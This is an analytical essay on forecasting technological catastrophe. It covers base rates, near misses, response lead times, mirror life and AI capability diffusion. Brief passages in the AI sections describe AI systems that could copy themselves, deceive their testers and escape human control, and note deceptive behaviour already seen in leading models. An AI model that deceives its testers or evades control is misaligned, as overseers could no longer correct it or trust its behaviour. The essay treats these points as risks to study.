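Engineered pathogens clearly belong in the same group as organisms. Nuclear weapons have effects like those of a natural disaster, and they make the worst possible war worse. AI resembles more than one group, because it can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and perhaps learn to coordinate in larger numbers than people can. For these reasons Steinhardt adds 10 percentage points to his 5 percent base rate for the next 25 years. His judgment about AI therefore accounts for two thirds of his 15 percent total, and the historical record accounts for the rest.

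The finding that no technology has caused a catastrophe depends partly on how the lists sort deaths. They count deaths in a war fought with aircraft and machine guns under war, and deaths in an epidemic that ships carried across an ocean under epidemics. Steinhardt stresses that most catastrophes had several causes. His data show that technology has rarely killed on this scale by itself, but not how much it contributed to the wars and epidemics.

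His search for features shared by past catastrophes also needs to cover cases where those features did not lead to catastrophe. Even if many catastrophes involved self-replicators, self-replicators might rarely cause them. Computer worms, for example, copy themselves and have done billions of dollars of damage without killing any noticeable share of humanity.

Steinhardt draws an analogy between animal extinctions and the risk from AI. Most predators do not wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defenses and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Human hunters escaped both limits because they could live on other food and reached animals that had never encountered humans. About a third of mammals died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4 percent expected at the usual rate, and humans were probably the main cause in many regions. By analogy, a self-copying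 AI system would be much more dangerous if it no longer needed people to supply its chips and electricity.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), finds the same record much less reassuring. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and being unable to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

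He hypothesizes that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. Devastation means at least 15 percent of humanity dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade, so a black ball need not be an existential catastrophe.

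Bostrom illustrates the idea with the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew how hard it would be to build a weapon. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very expensive to make. Suppose that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Sooner or later the secret would have spread, and a small fraction of the people who knew it would have destroyed cities. No government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. The world avoided this because physics happened to make bombs hard to build.

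Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that luck is hard to prove and that inventors do not choose what to invent at random. New technologies build on existing ones, so engineers can map what is possible and mark the dangerous areas in advance, much as a good mechanic knows which groups of a car's tens of thousands of parts tend to fail. Mirror life partly supports him, since scientists identified the danger before anyone had made such an organism. The method will work worst for inventions only loosely connected to existing knowledge, which are also the most likely to surprise people.

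The count of zero black balls drawn from the urn so far also covers only harm to the inventors. Bostrom notes that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and that the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped to eliminate the Neanderthals. Someone worried that an AI system might act against its makers could reasonably include these cases, which would raise the count above zero.

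### Counting technologies

The rule of succession, which the previous section applied to years, also works for technologies. If *N* technologies have arrived and none was catastrophic, the rule gives a 1/(*N* + 2) chance that the next one is catastrophic and an *m*/(*N* + *m* + 1) chance that at least one of the next *m* is.

| Harmless technologies counted | Chance for the next one | Chance for at least one of the next ten |
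|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 14% | 63% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

A historian of technology could list 100 past inventions, none of which caused a catastrophe, and estimate about a 1 percent chance that the next one will. Someone who counted only technologies powerful enough to threaten humanity might list five and estimate 14 percent. Both are drawing on the same history, and the fourteenfold difference comes entirely from which technologies they count.

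Harling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a tentative forum post, avoids making a list by treating a fixed amount of time or effort as one draw from the urn. The results for the coming century vary enormously:

- One draw for each of the 10,000 years since farming began gives a 1 percent chance of extinction.
- One draw for each of the last 250 years, when most technology appeared, gives 28 percent.
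- One draw for each year of a person's life since 1750 gives 62 percent.
- One draw for each billion dollars of world output since 1750 gives 90 percent.

When the numbers are large, the formula is close to *m*/(*N* + *m*), the coming century's share of all draws up to its end. Harling is right that counting output in millions instead of billions would hardly matter, because it changes *N* and *m* by the same factor. The choice between years and output matters a great deal, because output is growing so fast that most of it lies ahead. Steinhardt raises the related possibility that catastrophes keep pace with doublings of world output. If they did, there should now be many more of them in each decade, because output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. He doubts that the data show this, which is some evidence against the highest of these figures.

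The rule also assumes that a black ball exists. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected in a comment on Harling's post that Laplace's rule always predicts that an event will happen eventually, and said he would give some chance to there being no black balls. If that chance starts at one half, the estimate for the next technology after *N* harmless ones is 1/(*N* + 2)² instead of 1/(*N* + 2). After five technologies, that is 2 percent instead of 14 percent, and after 100 it is about one in 10,000 instead of 1 percent. The record doesn't show whether one half is the right starting point.

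### Which technologies belong in the count

A past technology is evidence about the next one only if it could have turned out badly for similar reasons. This criterion can replace personal taste in choosing a reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate the risk from a new technology.

Suppose one person thinks a powerful new technology has a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 20 percent. Five powerful technologies that proved harmless favor the lower estimate by 2.9 to 1 (0.99⁵ against 0.8⁵). The mechanical loom should not change either person's mind, because it would have been harmless whichever of them is right. If 95 inventions like looms and bicycles were added to the five and counted as equally good evidence, the ratio would rise to about 1.8 billion to 1, but nearly all of that apparent certainty would come from inventions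 that could never have killed everyone.

By this test the short list is better than the long one, but choosing what goes on it takes judgment. One person might list nuclear weapons, biological weapons, genetic engineering, fossil fuels, and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, while another might drop two of these or add three. The fairest method is to set the criteria before looking at outcomes. These could include how much energy a technology releases, whether it can spread by itself, and whether its effects are global. Technologies that partly meet the criteria can count as a fraction of a case. If the 95 lesser inventions each counted for a tenth as much as the five powerful ones, *N* would be 14.5 and the estimate for the next technology would be about 6 percent.

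The record is also incomplete, because many past technologies could still cause a catastrophe. The risk of nuclear war accumulates every year, so it is too early to count nuclear weapons as a harmless technology.

A count of zero also doesn't show how much effort the good result took. According to Bostrom, treaties and other work against proliferation are part of the reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. Many strategists think submarines made the Cold War safer, because neither side could hope to destroy all the other's missiles in a first strike. If safety depended on measures like these, the record supports optimism about the next technology only to the extent that people will take comparable measures in time.

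### Near misses

If we count only disasters, a technology that never came close to one looks the same as a technology that escaped by chance. Near misses can help distinguish the two, but each near miss is evidence about a different part of a risk estimate.

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, realized that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures never before seen on Earth. Bostrom recounts that Teller feared the heat might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, alerted his superior and ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first test, in July 1945, confirmed this result.

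The first atomic bomb test, which some scientists had feared would ignite the atmosphere, is evidence about how people handle such a danger. Physics ruled out ignition, so the test was not a narrow escape in the ordinary sense and should not raise anyone's estimate of how easily bombs can ignite the air. The scientists noticed the possible danger three years early, which is encouraging, but they then relied on a calculation they could check only by running the test. Bostrom asks what they would have done if the calculation had left a 1 percent chance of ignition that would take ten more years to resolve. He thinks fear of a German bomb might have led them to go ahead anyway.

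The Castle Bravo test of 1954 shows how wrong such a calculation can be. American scientists expected the bomb to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute to the explosion, but the other contributed even more. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

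Castle Bravo should raise the estimated chance that experts in a new field have overlooked something important, though it should not directly raise an estimate of extinction risk, because a 15-megaton explosion did not threaten humanity. By the argument in the first section, the chance of an oversight can matter more than a very small calculated risk. It is hard to say how much Castle Bravo should raise that chance, because people remember the test for its failed prediction, and the error rate depends on how many similar predictions succeeded. The size of the error also matters, since the yield was 2.5 times the prediction, and an error that large would overturn a safety calculation only if the margin of safety was smaller.

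The best-known false alarm of the Cold War came on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites registered five missile launches from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more missiles and told his superiors that the warning was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. How close this came to war remains uncertain, since Soviet leaders would still have had to decide to launch.

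One way to estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war from such incidents is to multiply the frequency of serious false alarms by the chance that one leads to war. If there had been one such alarm in 81 years, the rule of succession would put the chance that the next one leads to war at 1 in 3, and the yearly risk would be about 0.4 percent. With four alarms the yearly risk would be 0.8 percent, and with 20 it would be 1.1 percent. Finding more alarms in the archives therefore raises the estimate, but much less than proportionally, because each alarm that ended safely is also evidence that the safeguards work.

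The details of each case may be more informative than the count. Suppose, for illustration, that another officer in Petrov's place in 1983 would have reported the false alarm as a real attack half the time, and that Soviet leaders would then have launched one time in ten. The incident would have carried a 5 percent chance of war, so an analyst could count it as a twentieth of a war instead of counting 1983 as a quiet year. Historians would have to supply the real probabilities, and as Bostrom notes, scholars still dispute how much luck it took to get through the Cold War.

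### Failed predictions of doom

Another argument for reassurance is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a blog post, responds to Ryan Briggs, who applied a version of this argument to AI. Its main reply is again the anthropic shadow: if a prediction had been correct, nobody would be left to notice, so for all we know, the people who make such predictions may be good at it.

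The objections in the previous section apply here too. If each of ten independent predictions of extinction had had an even chance of coming true, humanity would have had about a one in a thousand chance of surviving all ten. Our survival is therefore good evidence that those predictions were less reliable than that.

It is more convincing to say that a track record belongs to a method of prediction. We can learn little about a warning based on measurements of a virus from the failures of preachers who relied on scripture. Briggs replied that warnings about AI have much the same structure as prophecies of a messiah, put in modern, secular terms. He also passed on another reader's suggestion that people may use familiar stories to describe a real but strange danger. The resemblance could arise whether or not the danger is real, so it is weak evidence either way.

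Some predictions fail because people act on them. Before 2000, computer scientists warned that programs storing only the last two digits of the year would break down, and organizations spent an estimated $100 billion on repairs. Little went wrong when 2000 arrived. But countries that had done little to prepare also had few problems, so the warning was probably exaggerated, even though people acted on it. To judge a failed prediction fairly, we need to know what would have happened without the precautions.

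The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) uses COVID-19 as an example of relying on base rates going badly. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extended the rising curve of infections and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world rarely changes that fast. The growthers were right. This suggests giving more weight to a warning when people can already observe the dangerous process and measure its growth. It does not show that growthers are usually right, since, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, other alarms came to nothing, such as the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910.

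Warnings can be worth heeding even if their record is poor. If only one warning in a hundred were true, a fully effective precaution would still be worth taking when the harm it prevented was more than a hundred times the burden it imposed. Modest preparations can pass that test, but drastic restrictions may not.

### Whether AI is an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They argue that its effects, though not small, will arrive over decades, because businesses have to develop products and reorganize work before a new capability changes much. Factories, for example, did not get large productivity gains from electricity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station.

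Narayanan and Kapoor think AI accidents should be compared to nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons, but no similar race developed over power stations, since a country that ran an unsafe one suffered much of the harm itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to catch dangerous AI systems through ordinary caution, by requiring reliable behavior in minor tasks before trusting a system with important ones.

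The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users set the pace. It cites the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. Its developer took it down briefly, and people kept relying on it for facts once it was restored. A deeper problem with the comparison to earlier technologies is that a loom or a turbine does not behave differently when inspected. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behavior, but they regard this as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. Their case for ordinary caution depends heavily on whether developers can do so.

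By 2026 the dispute had narrowed. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), says he accepted that AI's economic effects so far look like those of a normal technology but thought its risks abnormal, because new capabilities emerge that even the developers did not foresee. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay, also finds their view of the labor market more right than wrong over the next decade, and treats biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic danger.

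Kapoor and Narayanan agree that their argument about slow adoption does not cover misuse, since an attacker can cause harm without reorganizing a company. For misuse, they rely on other precedents. The American government once restricted encryption software because it might help criminals, then relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of secure online banking and commerce. Automated tools have long been better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and defenders have put them to good use, though for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. These cases are good evidence that societies can adapt to dangerous software, but none of them could plausibly have led to everyone being killed.

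Narayanan and Kapoor write that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, and the AI Futures Project quotes the passage in agreement. If they are right, a long list of harmless inventions cannot show that AI is safe or that it is dangerous. Electricity may be a good guide to how fast businesses adopt AI, but it could not copy itself or deceive the people testing it, so it is a poor guide to whether AI could escape human control. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are closer to AI in destructive power, but they do not make plans. If only those two are counted, the rule of succession gives a 25 percent chance that the next technology causes a catastrophe, but that figure comes much more from the rule's starting assumption than from anything that has happened.

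## How much warning past dangers gave, and how long the response took

A list of harmless inventions is little help to someone who has just received a warning and must decide how fast to act. It is more useful to know how much notice people had of earlier dangers, and how long they then took to protect themselves. Four dates are enough to compare cases that otherwise have little in common:

- the first credible warning
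- the time when the danger became real, or could have
- the decision to seek the first wide-ranging protective measure
- the day that measure took effect

The warning time is the interval between the first two dates, and the lead time is the interval between the last two. There is usually also a delay between the warning and the decision.

| | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | Ozone loss | COVID-19 | Mirror life |
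|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | August 1939 | September 1973 | June 1974 | December 2019 | December 2024 |
| Danger real or possible | August 1945 | 1973 | About 1980 | March 2020 at the latest | 2034 to 2054 (estimate) |
| Protective measure | Non-Proliferation Treaty | US safety guidelines | Montreal Protocol | Vaccines | None binding yet |
| Decision to seek it | December 1961 | July 1974 | March 1985 | January 2020 | – |
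| Measure in effect | March 1970 | June 1976 | January 1989 | December 2020 | – |
| **Warning time** | 6 years | None | About 6 years | 10 weeks at most | 10 to 30 years |
| **Delay before deciding** | 22 years | 10 months | 11 years | 2 weeks | 2 years so far |
| **Lead time** | 8 years 3 months | 1 year 11 months | 3 years 9 months | 11 months | Unknown |

None of the four completed measures took effect before the danger began. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force nearly 25 years after Hiroshima, and the first COVID-19 vaccine arrived nine months after the World Health Organization (WHO) called the disease a pandemic. Governments decided to seek treaties on nuclear weapons and ozone depletion only after those dangers had begun, so even treaties that took effect immediately would have come too late.

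Several of the dates are debatable. The warning time for the atomic bomb could be anything from six to twelve years, depending on whether it starts with Szilard's idea of a chain reaction in 1933, German chemists' discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, or Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in August 1939. The end date is also debatable, because the bombs of 1945 destroyed two cities but could not have destroyed humanity. Only the much larger arsenals of later decades might have done that. Scientists first described nuclear winter, the darkening and cooling that could spread the harm worldwide, in 1982 and 1983, when the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads, so that warning came after the danger had arrived.

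Five cases are also too few for an average to mean much, and they are famous partly because someone gave a warning that others eventually acted on. Attempts that failed have no lead time to measure. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946 and failed to achieve it, and governments spent years trying to add inspections to the 1972 treaty against biological weapons before giving up in 2001. So a typical attempt at protection probably takes longer than the table suggests, if it succeeds. And none of these dangers has caused an existential catastrophe, so people could act late, see what went wrong and try again.

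### Four responses that came late

Protection against recombinant DNA came faster than protection against the other three dangers. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which could cause tumors in rodents, into a common gut bacterium. He postponed the work after a colleague asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. By 1973 other scientists had an easier way to do such experiments, and a conference that summer led to a published letter of concern. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest kinds of experiment and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines.

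Researchers seem to have complied with this voluntary moratorium from the start. It lasted seven months, until about 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with precautions that depended on the risk of each experiment. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen.

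This research was easy to stop because a few laboratories did nearly all of it, their leaders knew each other, and most of them depended on public grants. The experiments turned out to be much safer than many people had feared, so the moratorium may not have averted a disaster.

Nuclear physics was a similarly small field in 1939, but an attempt to limit publication failed. Szilard asked physicists not to publish their results on chain reactions, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American physicists agreed to hold back papers in 1940, but the main facts were already public. Two years later a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

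The physicists expected a war, and each side had reason to fear that the other would get the bomb first. Einstein's letter urged Roosevelt to support faster research, so the United States used most of the six years of warning to build the weapon. Five countries had tested one by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and the treaty could only try to limit how many more got the bomb.

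In January 2012, after two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air, leading influenza researchers suspended such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year and then resumed. As with recombinant DNA, a small group could stop quickly, but did so only after someone had shown that the experiment worked.

The response to ozone depletion depended on industry as well as scientists. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, which was fairly easy because manufacturers had other propellants. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and insulating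 foam was harder, and governments did not call for a protocol to limit CFCs worldwide until March 1985.

Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The ozone hole was only part of the reason, since its cause was still unproven during the negotiations and delegates officially set it aside. The prospect of substitutes also mattered. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it believed it could develop replacements.

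The first version of the protocol required a 50 percent cut, which governments later tightened into an almost complete phase-out. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until around 2066. Measuring lead time only up to the date a law takes effect can therefore greatly underestimate how long it will be before people are safe.

The COVID-19 vaccines had the shortest lead time in the table because researchers had done much of the work beforehand. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on 10 January 2020, Moderna and the NIH settled on a vaccine design three days later, and Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The mumps vaccine, the previous record holder, had taken about four years in the 1960s. Researchers had learned from work on two earlier coronaviruses how to hold the spike protein in the shape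 that produces useful antibodies. Others had studied messenger RNA, which carries the instructions in these vaccines, for about thirty years. Governments also paid for factories before the trials were over.

The proposal to build an asteroid interceptor and store it takes the same approach. This works for dangers that resemble ones people have already studied, but even then it may be too slow. COVID-19, for example, had killed more than 1.8 million people by the end of 2020, according to official counts.

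### Mirror life

Planning for mirror life cannot rely on visible harm to speed up a decision, because by then prevention would have failed. Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once, but a laboratory might eventually make one.

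*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024) warned about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*. The 38 signatories included researchers who had long hoped to create them, and most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

1. Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and reversed molecules would not fit. In experiments, mirror proteins resist the cutting-up that immune cells need to do before they can raise an alarm, and they do not reliably lead to antibodies.
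2. Bacteria often slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead keep multiplying until they killed their host.
3. Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.
4. They would not starve. Common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no mirror-image form, and engineers could give a mirror strain the ability to eat ordinary sugar.

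Adamala and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis uncertain and asked for evidence against it.

If they are right, we have to rely almost entirely on prevention, because any response would be very weak. New drugs might protect some people, but WHO judges in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. Designers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone else could remove that safeguard later. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) likewise advises the US government to treat countermeasures and resilience as limited fallbacks.

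Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. Sebastian Oehm, one of the signatories, told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that scientists don't have mirror versions of all the parts and don't know how to assemble a living cell from nonliving parts, whether mirror or ordinary. The hardest part to make may be the ribosome, which builds proteins and consists of more than 50 proteins and intricately folded RNA.

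The usual estimate is that this will take 10 to 30 years. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) still gives that range two years after the warning, rather than 8 to 28, probably because the estimate is too rough for two years to matter. It could also be too long. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) mentions that AI and automation may speed up work on artificial cells, and that work could supply the recipe. The geneticist George Church, another signatory, is more worried than most. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him as saying that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from the published research, although that person would still be far from finishing.

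Scientists had warned of the danger much earlier. In 1992, a group writing in *Science* said mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life" (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). The warning had little effect. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two universities nearly $4 million toward designing and building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. The same year, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt at MIT to study biological risks, including mirror life (Ornes, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). If 1992 counts as the first credible warning, the warning time is 42 to 62 years, and more than thirty of those years passed before anyone examined the danger thoroughly.

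The second warning brought a much faster response. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that year that, as far as they knew, everyone who had been trying to create mirror bacteria had stopped. As in 1974, a small community stopped within months, this time before anyone was able to make what they were worried about.

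Institutions have moved more slowly. Ireland reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for research aimed at mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on possible misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but no major scientific body had declared one by February 2026. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board calls in *Mirror Life* for international safeguards to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations on what those safeguards should be. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the sale of long pieces of mirror DNA were under consideration.

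The earlier cases give a rough idea of how soon governments would have to begin. If negotiations started in December 2026 and went as fast as those for the Montreal Protocol, a treaty would take effect in September 2030. At the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would take effect in March 2035, just after the earliest date in the usual estimate for mirror life. Kalra and colleagues advise American policymakers to start on laws, treaties and other slow measures at the same time as quicker ones. Given these figures, that seems right even for someone who thinks mirror life is probably more than ten years away.

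*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) describes a rare opportunity to stop a global threat before it emerges. The nuclear case supports acting that early, because governments that wait until a few countries have a capability must persuade those countries to give up something they already value.

### The dispute over how dangerous mirror bacteria would be

Not everyone accepts that mirror bacteria would be catastrophic. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, expects them to be much less dangerous than drug-resistant pathogens. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics do not depend on chirality and should work on mirror bacteria, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily.

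WHO agrees that a few existing antibiotics might work, but not most. Even a very good antibiotic would protect only the people and animals that received it, so it would do little to protect forests, crops and wildlife. Perrin's point about immunity is more important, because if immune systems can recognize mirror bacteria, the first two steps of the argument become much weaker. Ireland reports that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain than the evidence on antibiotics, and that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, is offering grants for experiments on both. These experiments need only mirror molecules, not mirror organisms.

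Ecologists also disagree about whether mirror bacteria could spread in the wild. In *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues (2026) modeled competition between mirror and ordinary microbes. They concluded that mirror organisms were "highly unlikely" to establish themselves widely, because they would find less usable food and established species would outcompete them for it.

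In reply, six scientists who had worked on the 2024 warning or its technical report argued in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026) that the result depends on what kills bacteria. An organism spreads if it reproduces faster than it dies. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary bacteria in a lake grow at a rate of 1.0 a day and die at the same rate, with viruses and predators causing 0.8 of the 1.0 death rate. A mirror strain with access to less food might grow at only 0.5. It would disappear if it also died at 1.0, but if viruses and predators did not kill it, it would die at 0.2 and its population would increase by about 35 percent a day.

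Several models in the original paper assume that mirror and ordinary bacteria die at the same rate. Agashe and colleagues point out that mirror bacteria can invade when the models include a predator that attacks only ordinary bacteria. Pla-Mauri and colleagues regard that outcome as a special case that applies mainly to damaged ecosystems or unusually strong predators. Their critics answer that viruses, predators and immune systems cause much of the bacterial death in surface waters, living soils and animal tissues.

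The critics have the stronger argument, because it follows from the other side's own models. But nobody has measured how well real predators cope with mirror bacteria, and a predator that could digest them even slowly would reduce the bacteria's advantage.

Some of the disagreement is about who is raising the alarm. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, notes that public agencies paid for the early research on mirror biology, while philanthropies with ties to the existential-risk community have supported much of the recent work on its dangers. One author of the reply to the ecologists works for Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. These ties are a reason to want independent experiments, but they do not weaken the argument about death rates. The warning also gains some credibility because its signatories include people who gave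 up a research goal of their own.

The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of the warning, asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject in September 2025. Participants' views differed widely, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). One said much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was missing, and another said it was too early to choose measures to reduce it.

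### What a moratorium would cost

A ban on creating mirror organisms would sacrifice few benefits. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly and they are less likely to provoke an immune reaction. Mirror bacteria might produce these molecules cheaply, but chemists can already make many of them without any living organism. Adamala and colleagues therefore propose no new limits on most work with mirror molecules. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting held in January 2025, also distinguishes components from anything that can reproduce itself. Chemical synthesis makes a ban on mirror organisms much easier to accept, just as substitutes for CFCs made it easier to accept a ban on those chemicals.

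The earlier the stage of research at which the ban applies, the more useful research it would prevent. Adamala and colleagues would also ban making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. It is harder to decide whether to ban making a mirror ribosome, which could produce mirror proteins in a test tube much more conveniently than chemists can. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China who is trying to build one, has suggested that mirror-image research could lead to enzymes that break down plastic, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life*. At the National Academies workshop, one speaker thought the ribosome might be the place to stop, because it could lead to a system that copies itself. Another thought that major obstacles might remain between building a ribosome and creating a living mirror cell.

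A ban that also covered ordinary artificial cells would sacrifice the most potential benefits. Researchers hope to use these cells in medicine, farming and cleaning up pollution, and the National Academies found that such cells do not generally create new categories of risk. Adamala and colleagues do not propose such a ban, and they want most of this research to continue.

Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposes starting with a moratorium on research explicitly aimed at creating mirror cells, and settling the other limits at later conferences. Nobody is known to be doing such research, so the moratorium would require researchers to give up almost nothing and would change little at first. But it would discourage anyone from starting and give funders a clear rule.

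A voluntary moratorium also binds only the people who accept it. Oehm's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes this objection to a plan for agreed points at which researchers would stop and think. Such points may work well for legitimate scientists, but not for someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. The best protection against that person is for the remaining steps to stay difficult and expensive, and each step that legitimate scientists complete and publish makes the rest easier and cheaper. Oehm therefore wants the limit set well short of a living mirror cell, so that someone who goes slightly past it has not yet created the danger.

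## How much time society has had to adapt to new AI capabilities since 2025

After a company with an enormous computing budget builds an AI model that can do something new, other people become able to do the same thing for far less money. The steps toward mirror life also become cheaper to reproduce once someone has achieved them, but with AI this can take only months. Researchers have now measured this delay often enough to compare it with how long protective measures take.

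### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, coined the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It means the time between a capability's appearance in the most advanced AI systems and its wide availability. During that time, people can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it.

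The buffer ends because any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach. Chips improve, researchers find more efficient training methods, and developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. For example, if a capability first cost $100 million and the cost of matching it fell by two thirds each year, matching it would cost about $1.2 million after four years. Meanwhile, the cost of the best model keeps rising, which can hide how cheap older abilities have become. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year, according to its page *Open-weight models*.

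Falling costs make some rules much harder to enforce than others. A rule about the most advanced systems at any given time has to cover only the few companies able to build them, but a rule meant to keep one particular ability away from terrorists has to cover everyone who can afford that ability, a group that grows every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that bomb makers needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent restriction would become both more intrusive and less effective.

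Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Companies and governments can delay its end, for instance by keeping new models private for a while. Forecasters can bring its start forward by showing clearly that a dangerous capability is coming. Companies already test how much their models help people make biological weapons. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for one such capability, helping novices create known pathogens. Her suggestions for using these periods include training the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, screening DNA orders, and stockpiling protective equipment.

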